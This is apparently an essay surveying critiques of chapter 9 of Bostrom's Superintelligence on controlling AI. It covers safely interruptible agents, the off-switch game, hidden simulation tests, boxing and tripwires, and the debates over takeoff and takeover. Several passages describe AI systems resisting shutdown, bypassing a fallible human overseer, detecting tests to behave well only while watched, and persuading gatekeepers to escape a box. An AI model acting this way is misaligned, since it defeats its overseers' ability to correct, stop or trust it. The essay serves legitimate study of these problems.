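An agent that maximizes its reward, taking interruptions into account, does not generally have this property. In one of their small examples, the best behaviour is worth 2 if nobody interferes. If the operators interrupt the agent at least half the time at a certain point, the same behaviour is worth no more than 1.75. The agent can get 1.8 by avoiding that point, so it learns to do so.

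Whether a learning program has the property can depend on a detail of its arithmetic. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that estimate how much future reward each action will bring in each situation. After each step, they revise the estimate towards the reward just received, *r*, plus the value of what comes next, *Q*, multiplied by a discount factor, *γ*:

- Q-learning uses *r* + *γ* × (the highest *Q* among the possible next actions).
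- Sarsa uses *r* + *γ* × (the *Q* of the next action actually taken).

When a person shuts down the warehouse robot, the next action taken is the shutdown. Sarsa includes that action in its estimate of the value of going outside, so the estimate falls. Q-learning uses the best action available outside, which is still to carry a box, so its estimate does not fall. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain standard conditions and that Sarsa is not. They also showed that Sarsa can be fixed with a small change, which is to update it with an action the robot would ordinarily have chosen instead of the one forced on it. They did not know whether all methods could be fixed so easily, such as those that search directly for a good policy, or rule of behaviour.

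The proofs require that the button sometimes have no effect at first, because an agent that operators always stopped in a particular situation might never learn what to do there. The button's reliability then rises towards 100%. In one of the proofs, the chance that an interruption fails at step *t* is 1/log(*t* + 1), which, with natural logarithms, is still about 7% after a million steps. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether this chance could fall faster without losing the guarantee. They also assume that the designers have given the agent the correct reward for its task.

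"Safely Interruptible Agents" (2016), by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, mentions Bostrom once. It cites him and the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro for the concern that a superintelligent agent may resist being shut down because it would lose reward, and offers a "counter-example". This is an ideal agent that learns to behave optimally in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate, though no real computer could run the agent itself. Orseau and Armstrong prove that a version of it can be made safely interruptible, meaning that it will not try to stop a human from repeatedly forcing it to behave suboptimally.

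The result refutes the claim that every sufficiently capable learner must resist interruption. Bostrom's argument does not need that claim, since he allows that an AI with a special kind of motivation might accept limits. He worries about an AI that understands how a shutdown would affect its plans, whereas the ideal agent plans as if it will not be interrupted. The proof shows that people could design an agent without a motive to resist, but not that an AI built for other purposes would lack one. MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) described the work more modestly as "a new angle of attack" on corrigibility, the problem of building an AI that accepts correction.

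### The off-switch game

Orseau and Armstrong's agent learns to disregard interruptions. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) considered a robot that fully understands its off switch, and asked when it would have a reason not to disable the switch.

In their game, a robot is considering an action and moves first. It can act at once without asking the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or defer to her by proposing the action and waiting for her to decide whether to allow it. The robot aims to do what is best for her but is not sure how good the action would be. She cannot write down exactly what she wants, but she can judge the proposal.

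Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 0.9 chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 0.1 chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average. If the human never errs, she will allow the action when it is good and switch the robot off when it is bad, so deferring to her is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average. The robot gains 2 by deferring because she prevents the bad outcome, and it can only benefit from the information her decision provides.

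Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that if the human is perfectly rational, deferring to the human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

The result changes when the human makes mistakes. Suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 0.9 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.1 × 20 × *e*, or 9 − 11*e*.

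| Chance that the human errs | Value of deferring | Value of acting at once | Better choice for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 7 | Defer |
| 10% | 7.9 | 7 | Defer |
| About 18% | 7 | 7 | Equal |
| 30% | 5.7 | 7 | Act at once |

If the human errs more than about 18% of the time, the robot does better for her, by its own estimate, if it bypasses her. This limit depends heavily on how sure the robot is that the action is good. If it were 99% sure, acting at once would be worth 9.7 and deferring would be worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, where *e* is her error rate, so it would defer only if she erred less than about 2% of the time. If it were completely sure, any chance of a mistake would make it bypass her.

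The paper's own model of human error is slightly different, with mistakes becoming rarer as more is at stake, but the conclusion is similar. Its example is an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

The toddler example is a problem for anyone who wants to use the game against Bostrom. MIRI predicted in its footnote that a superhuman AI would not trust people to know better than it does. The game suggests that if such an AI were confident about what people wanted and thought them poor judges of its plans, it would have a reason to bypass them even while trying to help. Later work did not remove this difficulty. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also noted that the robot cannot always trust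 the human to be rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) found that a robot dealing with a fallible human will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

Designers can make a robot too uncertain about what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a company that builds robots for customers it has not met. Each robot receives imperfect evidence of what its customer wants, and it is most useful when its uncertainty matches the quality of that evidence. If the company makes the robot more uncertain than that, the robot defers more readily but does less good. The loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from, which suggests that oversight will make AIs less useful as they take on more complicated decisions.

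The game also has only one round, and the human is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. The authors point out that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide whether to act. More fundamentally, they assume a robot that is already trying to serve the human. The switch stays available because of what the robot wants, which makes the solution a form of motivation selection in Bostrom's terms. Yampolskiy (2020), however, in *On Controllability of AI*, still listed shut-off mechanisms under capability control, which he called at best a temporary measure.

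Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues began with a 1951 radio talk in which Alan Turing imagined people keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". They did not cite Bostrom or present the game as an answer to him. They used it to test the informal arguments about whether switching a machine off would be difficult, and found support for both sides. A machine that is certain of its objective has a reason to disable its switch unless the human is perfectly rational, but designers can weaken that reason by making the machine appropriately uncertain about its objective.

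### Whether a red button comes too late

Newspapers called the work on interruptibility a "big red button" for dangerous AI. Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz, who study human–robot interaction at Tufts University, objected to relying on any such button. In *The "Big Red Button" Is Too Late* (2018), they discuss safe interruptibility, the off-switch game and the researcher Mark Riedl's proposal to divert a robot into a simulated world when someone presses the button. They grant, for the sake of argument, that all of these work as intended, but object that somebody must first notice that something is wrong, and the proposals do not explain how anyone would do so.

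By the time of a shutdown, the system may already have done harm or learned habits that switching it off does not correct. One of their examples is an autonomous car that gradually "unlearns" how to recognise pedestrians waiting at crossings, because it reaches its destination sooner when it does not slow down for them. The car has not resisted anyone, and its passengers might have no reason to switch it off until it hit somebody.

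Arnold and Scheutz would prefer designers to build explicit ethical principles into an AI, so that people could verify in advance how it would behave. They expect many systems to be too opaque for this, and for those they propose an "ethical core", a layer of software beneath the AI that the AI can neither detect nor alter. From time to time, the core copies the AI and puts the copy into a realistic simulation, where it faces a situation with a clearly right response, while the original carries on working. The core discards the copy if it behaves properly, but otherwise shuts down both the copy and the original, without needing the AI's cooperation.

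Arnold and Scheutz give the example of a rescue robot that earns credit for every wounded person it reports and learns that it can earn more by injuring healthy people. A test in simulation might expose this before the robot hurt anyone. The core resembles the tripwires in Bostrom's chapter, though Arnold and Scheutz do not make the comparison.

They do not present their proposal as a reply to Bostrom either. They cite *Superintelligence* as a source of the public's interest in renegade machines, and argue that systems can do real harm without being superintelligent. Volkswagen's cars, for instance, contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during them.

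The Volkswagen case also exposes the weakness of Arnold and Scheutz's own method, because a system that recognises a test can pass it and behave differently afterwards. This is close to Bostrom's reason for distrusting a clean record. Arnold and Scheutz accept that their method depends on concealing the test, and that a pass does not guarantee good behaviour. They hope to make cheating difficult by varying the scenarios and by using problems that they believe are easy to generate together with a solution but hard to solve from the problem alone. That might stop a system from faking an answer it could not work out, but not one that could work out the right answer and gave it only when it detected signs of a test.

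## The view that the chapter reasons about a speculative machine

Bostrom finds fault with most of the control methods he discusses because a superintelligence might get around them. Several computer scientists objected that he assumed this machine's powers without showing that anything could have them. If they are right, a box or a tripwire may be a better safeguard than he thinks, because the AI will be weaker than the one he imagines.

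Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, made this case most fully in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review that the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the following year. He thought the first three chapters were the best survey he had seen of the possible routes to superhuman intelligence, but he found serious flaws in the discussion of dangers and strategies that fills most of the rest of the book. His objections mainly concern the book's wider claims. The only proposal he discusses from chapter 9 is restraining an AI by making it suspect that it is in a simulation.

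### Davis on intelligence and power

Bostrom's equation for takeoff, which divides optimization power by recalcitrance, treats intelligence as a single quantity. Davis expected Bostrom to defend this as a simplification, but thought the argument for a quick takeoff depended on it. Engineers can measure a machine's speed or memory, but nobody knows how these relate to intelligence, and they don't seem to explain why one person is cleverer than another.

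Bostrom repeats Yudkowsky's observation that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and a man. Davis agreed, but denied that AI developers would therefore cross the smaller gap quickly. He argued that researchers know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about the abilities everyone shares, because minds like his are so rare. He also rejected the idea that a human-level machine would become superintelligent just by running faster, because a machine running at a tenth of the speed can do the same things in ten times the time.

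Davis also doubted that more intelligence would bring a matching increase in power. Bostrom points out that a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans spectacular power over the physical world. Davis replied that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. He suggested that a superintelligence might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse.

He was most scornful of what he called "virtual omnipotence". In Bostrom's scenarios, he wrote, the AI soon surpasses everyone in technology and psychological manipulation, and can outsmart eight billion people who don't want to be enslaved. He saw the same belief in Bostrom's hope that a friendly superintelligence could virtually eliminate the risks from asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics, end wars, and solve the problems of philosophy.

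### Bensinger's reply

Rob Bensinger answered Davis in MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015). He called Davis's review one of the more substantive critiques of MIRI's assumptions he had seen, but complained that it attributed stronger claims to Bostrom than the book contains. Bostrom never says that building a generally intelligent machine is easy, that intelligence can be infinite, or that it makes anyone omnipotent. Bensinger wrote that humans are not omnipotent either, but still have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees.

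The book supports Bensinger on the equations. Bostrom says they are "intended for illustration only" and adds in a note that one could represent cognitive ability in many dimensions instead. One of his example curves reaches infinity after 18 months, though he says a real system would reach physical limits first. But Davis had explained in a footnote that he meant a quantity bounded only by the size of the universe, so he and Bostrom were closer on this point than Bensinger's summary suggests. *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, found no significant misrepresentation in Davis's review and agreed that Bostrom's chapter on takeoff would have been stronger if it had treated intelligence as several abilities.

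Bensinger thought a quick takeoff was still likely even if intelligence has several parts. He quoted the philosopher David Chalmers's version of the argument, which doesn't mention intelligence. In this version, people may create systems that program better than people do, those systems may create still better programmers, and other reasoning abilities may improve along with programming. Bensinger left open whether those other abilities would keep up.

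Suppose an AI's programming ability doubles every month, while its scientific judgement rises each month by a tenth of its starting level. After a year it is 4,096 times as good at programming, but only 2.2 times as good at deciding what is worth trying. If the weaker ability limits the pace of research, the AI has made a modest gain, but if better programming can make up for weak judgement, the gain is enormous. Neither Davis nor Bensinger had evidence about which of these is closer to the truth.

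Bensinger had a better answer on speed, arguing that saving time is exactly what makes a fast machine dangerous. Bostrom notes that physics allows a machine to run at least a million times faster than a brain. At that speed, an AI could do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour. Bensinger conceded that if a breakthrough required a huge particle accelerator, the AI would have to wait for someone to build it and would be easier to monitor.

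This concession helps the case for physical containment, although Bensinger does not apply it to chapter 9. A project might take human scientists ten years, half of it spent thinking and half running experiments. An AI that thinks a million times faster would finish the thinking in under three minutes, but the experiments would still take five years. If experiments made up only 1% of the work, the project would take about five weeks. A boxed AI can run experiments only through its keepers, so the box preserves this delay. It slows mathematics and software design much less, because the AI may need only to think.

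Bensinger also replied to the comparison with elephants. He argued that engineers can give a machine advantages that are hard for evolution to produce, such as much faster signals and the ability to copy itself, so their absence in animals is weak evidence that they aren't feasible. This answers the comparison but does not establish how large a machine's advantage would be, which Bensinger did not claim to know. He thought that unexpected obstacles might hold AI back, but that it would be reckless to count on them.

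Davis overstated what Bostrom claims about a superintelligence's power, but he was right that Bostrom says little about what it could *not* do, beyond acknowledging physical limits. This makes it hard to tell when a safeguard would be strong enough. Still, most of the objections in chapter 9 require much less than omnipotence. A box can fail if the AI is far more persuasive than its gatekeeper, and a clean record can mislead developers if the AI understands them well enough to hide its aims. Davis's doubts most weaken the objection to incentive methods, which depends on an AI so powerful that nobody can penalise it.

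The two men also drew opposite conclusions from similar thought experiments. Bensinger imagined sending someone a thousand years into the past with all the modern knowledge and technology they wanted, and thought they could become dominant. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019), Davis imagined putting a genius of 2019 into a Neolithic village, where the villagers could kill him however much he knew. Only Bensinger's traveller brings tools. Physical containment is meant to keep an AI in the genius's position, so Davis's example is a better argument for containment than for ignoring the problem.

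### Whether ethics is an easier problem

Davis objected most to Bostrom's view that giving a machine acceptable values is especially hard. Bostrom had written that programmers would have to define moral terms down to machine operations and memory addresses, and had used the complexity of computer vision to show how daunting this was. Davis pointed out that vision is itself a central problem in AI, which Bostrom assumes somebody will solve. He thought that getting an AI to understand contemporary human ethics was one of the field's easier problems. An AI that was a master manipulator would need this understanding anyway, he argued, since people distrust anyone who seems completely amoral. He did not see what would make it technically difficult to get an AI that understood human morality to follow it.

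As a minimum standard, Davis suggested that developers choose a group of admirable dead people, whose preferences the AI could not manipulate, and instruct it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. The AI would know them from their biographies. Davis meant the rule to stop an AI from enslaving or exterminating people, not to guide its everyday decisions. He would rather trust an AI guided by the morality of 2014, or even of 1700, than rely on Bostrom's hope that a superintelligence might discover a better morality than ours. He thought his standard was much safer, because the better morality might recommend replacing us.

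Bensinger replied that an AI could understand morality without becoming moral, just as a person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them. He also thought developers could more easily tell whether a program was getting better at visual puzzles than at ethics, because people disagree about the right answers to ethical questions, and a program that gets them wrong may be no less powerful. Developers could ask an advanced AI to work out the ethics for them, but they would first need to know that it was answering honestly.

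This last point is hard for Davis to answer, especially given his own remark about manipulation. If an AI has to know what its overseers consider moral in order to manipulate them, the same knowledge would help it appear moral. Davis also admitted that his rule could not work until an AI had a very powerful understanding of the world, though he noted that the same was true of Bostrom's solutions. Developers would need some other protection until then, and for as long as they were unsure whether the AI was following the rule. Bostrom gives capability control a similar temporary role.

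Bensinger compared Davis's argument to one by the AI researcher Richard Loosemore. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Loosemore discussed the familiar scenarios in which an AI meant to be friendly does something monstrous. He claimed that the machines in these scenarios are so logically incoherent that people can dismiss them as extremely implausible. He expected such an AI to notice the fault in its design and modify itself to become more stable and probably safer. But it would do so only if it cared about what its makers had meant as well as what they had programmed, and making it care about that is a large part of the control problem.

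### The limits Davis would impose

Despite his scepticism, Davis considered a general AI potentially dangerous and recommended giving it an off switch that it cannot block, which he thought would be very easy. He also recommended that conventional, well-understood programs run anything with great physical power, such as an electricity grid or nuclear weapons, and that people protect those programs from sabotage by AIs as they already do from sabotage by humans. He added that nobody should write a program that treats all the world's resources as available for a single task.

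Davis rejected the assumption that people must accept nearly omnipotent machines as part of their future. He was even willing to consider rules that would stop AI research well short of human-level intelligence, modeled on the guidelines biologists drew up at Asilomar for recombinant DNA research. Such rules would go further than any of Bostrom's capability controls, which are meant for an AI that somebody has already decided to build.

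The Forum contributor replied that Bostrom's tripwires are a more sophisticated kind of off switch, and that Bostrom had discussed how they might fail. The two sides disagree because they imagine different machines. Davis's switch is reliable if its designers know more about it than the AI can find out, and Bostrom objects that a superintelligence might find out more than they expect. In his 2019 interview, Davis still thought an AI's makers could easily keep the ability to turn it off, except when a system had become too costly to switch off or malicious people had built it to resist being switched off. He put the chance that autonomous AI would be one of humanity's major problems within two hundred years at less than 1 percent. He said that startling progress in machine understanding would change his timeline, and that he would also reconsider if certain kinds of AI turned out to pursue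 their own purposes single-mindedly.

Davis dismissed the simulation idea as belief in a God who punishes sin, restated for modern philosophers. Even if a simulator exists, he wrote, nobody has strong grounds for thinking it rewards virtue. A reader of *Superintelligence 13* made much the same objection two months later. Davis was less fair when he wrote that Bostrom considers the idea "at length" as a way of solving the problem, since Bostrom does not rely on it.

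### Lawrence on prediction and data

Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, also thought Bostrom's machine was implausible, but his reason was that it could predict too far ahead. He published his critique, *machine learning futures 6* (2016), on his own website in May. It covers the book as a whole and does not assess boxing or the other methods in chapter 9. Twelve days earlier, he had posted a rougher and more hostile draft, *review of superintelligence* (2016), which called the book "technopop philosophy".

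Lawrence argued that intelligent decisions depend on predictions, and that errors in a prediction accumulate, so more computing power helps little beyond a certain point. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, for example, starting with measurements a thousand times more accurate extends the forecast by only about ten days, and measurements a million times more accurate extend it by about twenty. Lawrence compared this to machine tools, which people used to make ever more precise tools until they approached physical limits. He expected intelligence to reach a limit too. However, he tended to agree with Bostrom that the limit was far above human ability, which considerably weakens the objection.

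*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), by Sebastian Benthall, makes a related argument using a mathematical model of a reasoning agent. Benthall claims that the catastrophe Bostrom describes requires an AI to become much better at prediction very quickly by modifying itself, and that there are important limits to how much it can improve this way.

A limit on foresight would make it harder for the AI in Bostrom's scenarios to plan a takeover years in advance while pretending to be harmless. But it would do little to protect a gatekeeper, because the AI would only have to predict how one person would respond during a conversation.

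Lawrence called Bostrom's AI a "savant idiot", a brilliant machine that does very stupid things. His main example was the AI that has made a million paperclips but keeps using resources in case it has miscounted. Lawrence thought an intelligent agent would respond to such doubt by suspending judgement and doing nothing, since acting wastes energy.

Whether Lawrence is right depends on what the machine's goal includes. Suppose success is worth 1 to the AI, it thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance it has miscounted, and another count would halve that chance. The recount is then worth 0.0000005. The AI will stop if its goal subtracts even 0.000001 for the energy and materials a recount uses, but it will keep counting if the goal subtracts nothing, which is the case Bostrom had in mind. Lawrence's point is useful advice to designers, but it does not show that every intelligent machine would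 follow it.

Lawrence also argued that a machine with one simple final goal would not be superintelligent, because even the simplest human balances many conflicting goals. Bostrom separates intelligence from goals, so that a very intelligent agent could want almost anything. Brundage illustrated this with someone as clever as Einstein who wants only to count blades of grass. After Bensinger and another reader told Lawrence that his definition of intelligence was imprecise, he specified that intelligence means using information to save energy "in pursuit of a given task". This definition allows a machine to be extremely intelligent at a pointless task, which makes it closer to Bostrom's than Lawrence seems to have noticed.

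Lawrence's remarks on communication bear more directly on boxing. By his rough estimates, a computer might do ten calculations for every bit it can send, while a human brain does about ten trillion. People can therefore communicate only a small part of their thinking, whereas computers can share nearly everything they compute. He thought some human abilities might result from this limit, in which case no machine could surpass people at everything without being limited in the same way. A boxed machine that can give only short typed answers is limited in this way, and so loses one of the largest advantages that Lawrence thought computers have.

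Lawrence considered data the book's most serious omission. The AI of 2016 worked because it had far more data, much of it personal, than any human uses for a similar task. It could already predict people's behaviour without being intelligent in Bostrom's sense. Lawrence saw this reliance on data as an opportunity, since governments could influence the technology by changing the rules on data. Such rules resemble stunting an AI by limiting its information. But a rule that worked on the machines Lawrence described, which need enormous amounts of data, might fail on Bostrom's, which would not.

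His last argument was that people prepare for the wrong future. Jules Verne correctly predicted in 1865 that people would travel to the moon, but thought they would be fired there from a very large gun. Detailed plans for controlling a machine that nobody can yet describe may be equally misdirected. The objection is good against reward tokens, which assume a particular kind of goal, but weaker against physical containment, which Bostrom valued partly because it works with many designs.

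### The dispute over dates

Critics could also argue that Bostrom's machine was speculative by asking AI researchers when they expected it. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, did so in March 2016. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sent his anonymous, one-question poll to 193 of its Fellows. Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" and asked when they thought "we" would achieve it. Eighty Fellows (41%) replied.

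| When superintelligence will arrive | Number of replies | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Within a decade | 0 | 0% |
| 10 to 25 years from now | 6 | 7.5% |
| More than 25 years from now | 54 | 67.5% |
| Never | 20 | 25% |

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September and concluded that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity. He meant the results to correct a 2012–2013 survey by Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller, which he described as Bostrom's main source of data on when human-level AI would arrive.

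Müller and Bostrom asked survey respondents when a machine would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports that the median respondent thought there was a 50% chance of this by 2040, and that the groups interested in AGI gave the earliest dates. The median date for a 90% chance was 2075. Respondents also put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome for humanity at about one in three.

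Etzioni had some reason to question the sample. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who ran a larger survey, noted in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that only 29 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents came from a list of the hundred most cited authors in AI. The largest group, 72 people, had attended a conference on AGI and were presumably more likely than most researchers to expect AGI.

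Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They objected that Etzioni had asked only about dates, and had inferred that respondents saw no threat by treating anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" and was surprised to be counted in that group. By the same reasoning, they wrote, people should ignore climate change. They also noted that Müller and Bostrom had asked highly cited researchers about the danger, and that more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. Only 29 had replied, so that could be as few as 15 people.

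Dafoe and Russell claimed that the two surveys were entirely consistent. This is plausible for the dates, since a researcher who thought human-level AI had an even chance of arriving by 2040, and expected superintelligence some years later, would have chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll. Walsh was more cautious, finding the results difficult to compare because the questions differed, but he thought they looked similar if one matched Etzioni's question to the date for a 90% chance. But the 20 Fellows who answered "never" were rejecting Bostrom's machine altogether, and Etzioni did not ask them why.

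Etzioni responded in November 2016, apologizing for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He maintained that scientists should use data to assess claims about AI risk, and agreed that the media had misrepresented the implications of Bostrom's work.

Brundage had already made that complaint in his 2015 review for the journal *Futures*. In his view, a series of opinion pieces that tried to debunk worries about AI by listing what current systems could not do had missed the point of the book, which was that highly intelligent machines might be decades away, but keeping them safe was difficult enough to justify starting the research now. In *The Value Loading Problem* (2015), Yudkowsky similarly wrote that his concern about superintelligence did not mean he thought it would happen soon.

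This defence works against critics who object only that the machine is far off. It does not answer Davis and Lawrence, who doubted that the machine would have the powers Bostrom describes, whenever it arrived, and Brundage did not claim that it did. He wrote that the book "hardly settles the issue" of whether an AI could improve itself so quickly. He cited Grace, who had found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology reliably speeds up its progress, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who thought that growing complexity might block machines' progress. Bengio added that people would have better access to knowledge by then. If so, an AI's overseers would be more capable than the unaided gatekeepers in Bostrom's chapter.

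AI Impacts published its latest survey in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the combined answers of 1,580 researchers, collected in December 2024, put the chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042 at 50%. This date suggests how long developers may have to work on containment, but it does not show whether a box would hold the machine they build.

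## The view that the chapter wrongly pictures a single system

Most of chapter 9 is about one AI and the people who built it. They box it, reward it, stunt it or monitor it, and Bostrom asks whether it could get around these controls. Some critics thought this picture was misleading however capable the AI might be. They expected a powerful AI to exist among many others, and competing groups of people to disagree about what to do with it.

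Bostrom concentrates on one AI because he thinks the leading project might gain a decisive strategic advantage. Danaher's *Bostrom on Superintelligence (4)* (2014) lists this "first mover thesis" as one of three behind Bostrom's argument that superintelligence could end in disaster. If the thesis is false, an AI that escaped its box might still cause a serious accident, but other people and other AIs could respond.

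### Whether one project could outrun the world

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had spent nine years as an AI researcher and had debated the speed of takeoff with Yudkowsky in 2008. When he read *Superintelligence* in 2014, he accepted that machines would eventually do almost all mental tasks better than people. But he could not see how one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could go within weeks from being weaker than a single person to being able to take over the world.

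Hanson complained that Bostrom gave no argument for expecting this. That is too strong, since Bostrom argues at length that a system able to improve itself could advance quickly, but Hanson was asking why it would advance so much faster than everyone else. In his view, "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks, which requires thousands of good software components. No single part makes a machine intelligent, so no single discovery would improve all its abilities at once. Better software might make it easier to write still better software, but other projects would benefit too.

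Suppose a project starts with a thousandth of the world's ability to improve software. To equal everyone else combined, it must double its ability about ten more times than they do. If it doubles every month and the others don't improve, it catches up in about ten months. If the others double every month and a half, it needs about thirty months. If they also double every month, it never catches up.

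A project could try to widen the gap by keeping its discoveries secret, as Hanson thought Bostrom was assuming. But it would then earn nothing from selling them and have less money to grow. A strict box would reduce its income further, because the AI could not serve customers directly. If Hanson is right, containment makes a runaway lead less likely but also costs the project more money.

Hanson drew his evidence from the history of software. He had never seen one overall system design do hugely better than other reasonable designs, and he thought most progress had come from cheaper hardware. This is a good reason to doubt that a small team will suddenly gain a large lead, but the evidence comes from a period when people did nearly all the research. He made an exception for software copies of human brains, which might bring a sudden gain because a copy that almost works is not very useful.

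### Peace without shared values

Hanson also argued that people could live safely with AIs whose values differed from theirs. Grace listed this argument under the heading "Control through social integration" in her notes for *Superintelligence 13*. She summarised him as saying that people trust their neighbours because they share institutions that keep the peace, not because they are confident that they share values.

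Hanson had made the argument before the book appeared, in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to David Chalmers, who had warned that a powerful AI with the wrong values would bring disaster. Hanson answered that people have the same reasons to fear robots as to fear foreigners. They may instinctively distrust strangers, worry that richer people will outbid them, or expect war and theft. He thought the instinct was a poor guide, because trade, contracts, law and treaties now keep the peace among people who are very unlike one another. He added that people who fear being outbid may even prefer others to have different values, since someone who wants a house by the sea is better off if the rich want to live in the mountains.

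Hanson recommended that humans and AIs live among each other, so that many alliances would include both, and that AIs use the same institutions to settle disputes with each other as with people. He did not claim that AIs would be harmless or that their values would not matter.

Shared institutions might protect people who have become weak. Suppose humans own 2% of the world's wealth and AIs own the rest. The AIs could gain that 2% by seizing all human property, but they would end up poorer if this damaged the law so badly that they then lost more than about 2% of their own property to theft and disputes. The protection depends on the AIs being unable to rob humans without weakening the law for themselves. If the law already treats humans as a separate class, the AIs can remove their rights and lose little, which is a good reason to follow Hanson's advice about using the same institutions.

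In *An Outside View of AI Control* (2017), Hanson applied this reasoning to a peaceful world in which software does almost every job and no AI has suddenly pulled ahead. He named Bostrom's book among those that mainly assumed the opposite. He expected most software to do narrow tasks, where the main dangers are that it does them badly or that someone hostile takes control of it. Misunderstood goals would matter more in broad tasks such as investment, management, law and government, and people would know to take extra care there. If control failed, those who relied on the system would suffer most. For instance, investors who let an AI run a firm might lose their money, and people who let an AI choose their dates might be badly matched.

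He therefore doubted that early work on controlling AI was urgent. He argued that people a thousand years ago would have learned little by trying to work out how to control a modern company, and that it was not too late to start once such companies existed. He suggested saving money for later research or improving institutions that would be useful whatever happened.

Hanson's scenario is less comfortable than this suggests. He thought an AI economy might double every month, and that wars and revolutions might become more frequent in proportion to economic growth. The world economy was doubling about every fifteen years, so growth would be 180 times faster, and an upheaval that now happens once a century would happen roughly every seven months. Hanson acknowledged that people who did not speed up with the economy would be in more danger unless they had fast allies to protect them. But he thought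 humans could reasonably hope for at least modest protection in the short run if they shared law and similar institutions with advanced software.

*Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, a reply to Hanson, lists reasons to treat AI risk as urgent that do not depend on a single AI taking over the world. It starts with property rights, on which Hanson's case relies heavily. Courts protect people who cannot defend themselves as long as someone powerful enforces the judgments. In the future Hanson describes, the enforcers would be AIs, so people would still need some assurance about how those AIs would behave.

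### Rivals who take fewer precautions

Hanson expected many competing parties to make the world safer, but the political scientist in Grace's reading group expected them to make it more dangerous. The political scientist's comment was the most direct statement of the charge in the discussion of *Superintelligence 13*, though it was aimed more at other readers of chapter 9 than at Bostrom. The political scientist thought these readers were assuming that everyone who designed an AI would behave in much the same benign way, when rogue states could hire technical talent and arms races could get out of hand even among countries that were not rogues.

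For example, a government might keep its own AI in a strict box but connect it to outside systems after hearing that a rival had done the same. Even a perfectly designed box would then fail to protect anyone. The political scientist said that this did not exactly refute the technical ideas, but warned that people who ignored international competition risked "spinning fairy tales".

This is also a problem for Hanson, because courts and police work best inside a country, where one authority can enforce its decisions, and much less well between states that keep military research secret. The reader who had imagined stopping a runaway AI with a worldwide blackout expected that only such a disaster would bring the two sides' values close enough to establish a global regulator.

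Jason Pittman and Courtney Soboleski, of Capitol Technology University in Maryland, made a more general complaint in *A Cyber Science Based Ontology for Artificial General Intelligence Containment* (2018). They wrote that containment research "presupposes a binary world" in which an AGI is in a zero-sum fight with everyone else. They supported this by citing Bostrom's earlier work and a paper by Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy. They cited *Superintelligence* elsewhere for the idea of containment but did not discuss chapter 9.

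They also wrote that containment rests on the assumption that an AGI will intentionally harm people. That assumption does not fit Bostrom's paperclip maker, which is dangerous because people and their resources are in its way. Bostrom also does not think the interests of people and AIs must always conflict, and his reward tokens are meant to give both sides something they want.

Pittman and Soboleski's alternative was an ontology, an organised vocabulary for describing a subject. They compiled it from terms in the academic literature and had not yet tested it. It has three kinds of agent: humans, AGIs and the "cyber world" in which they meet. Humans may act individually or as a society, and AGIs individually or as a swarm. Any of these groups may attack first, to forestall a threat or in response to one, and the other side then defends itself.

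The scheme usefully allows for a human attacker. Bostrom's discussion of boxing mostly concerns an AI trying to get out, but someone outside might want to steal, sabotage or release it. Protecting a box against outsiders requires security measures like those used for other valuable software. However, the scheme still sorts every active relationship into attack or defence, so it does not go far beyond the binary picture the paper criticised. It has no category for contracts or trade, the relationships that matter most to Hanson.

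### Limited systems that work together

Drexler, an engineer at Bostrom's own institute who is best known for nanotechnology, offered the most detailed alternative. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), he proposed that developers build many limited specialists instead of one system that knows everything. The proposal addressed a difficult case in which AIs can already improve themselves rapidly, nobody can see how they work, and commercial pressure ensures that people will use them before anyone has solved the control problem. He also called *Superintelligence* the broadest and deepest exploration of the dangers so far.

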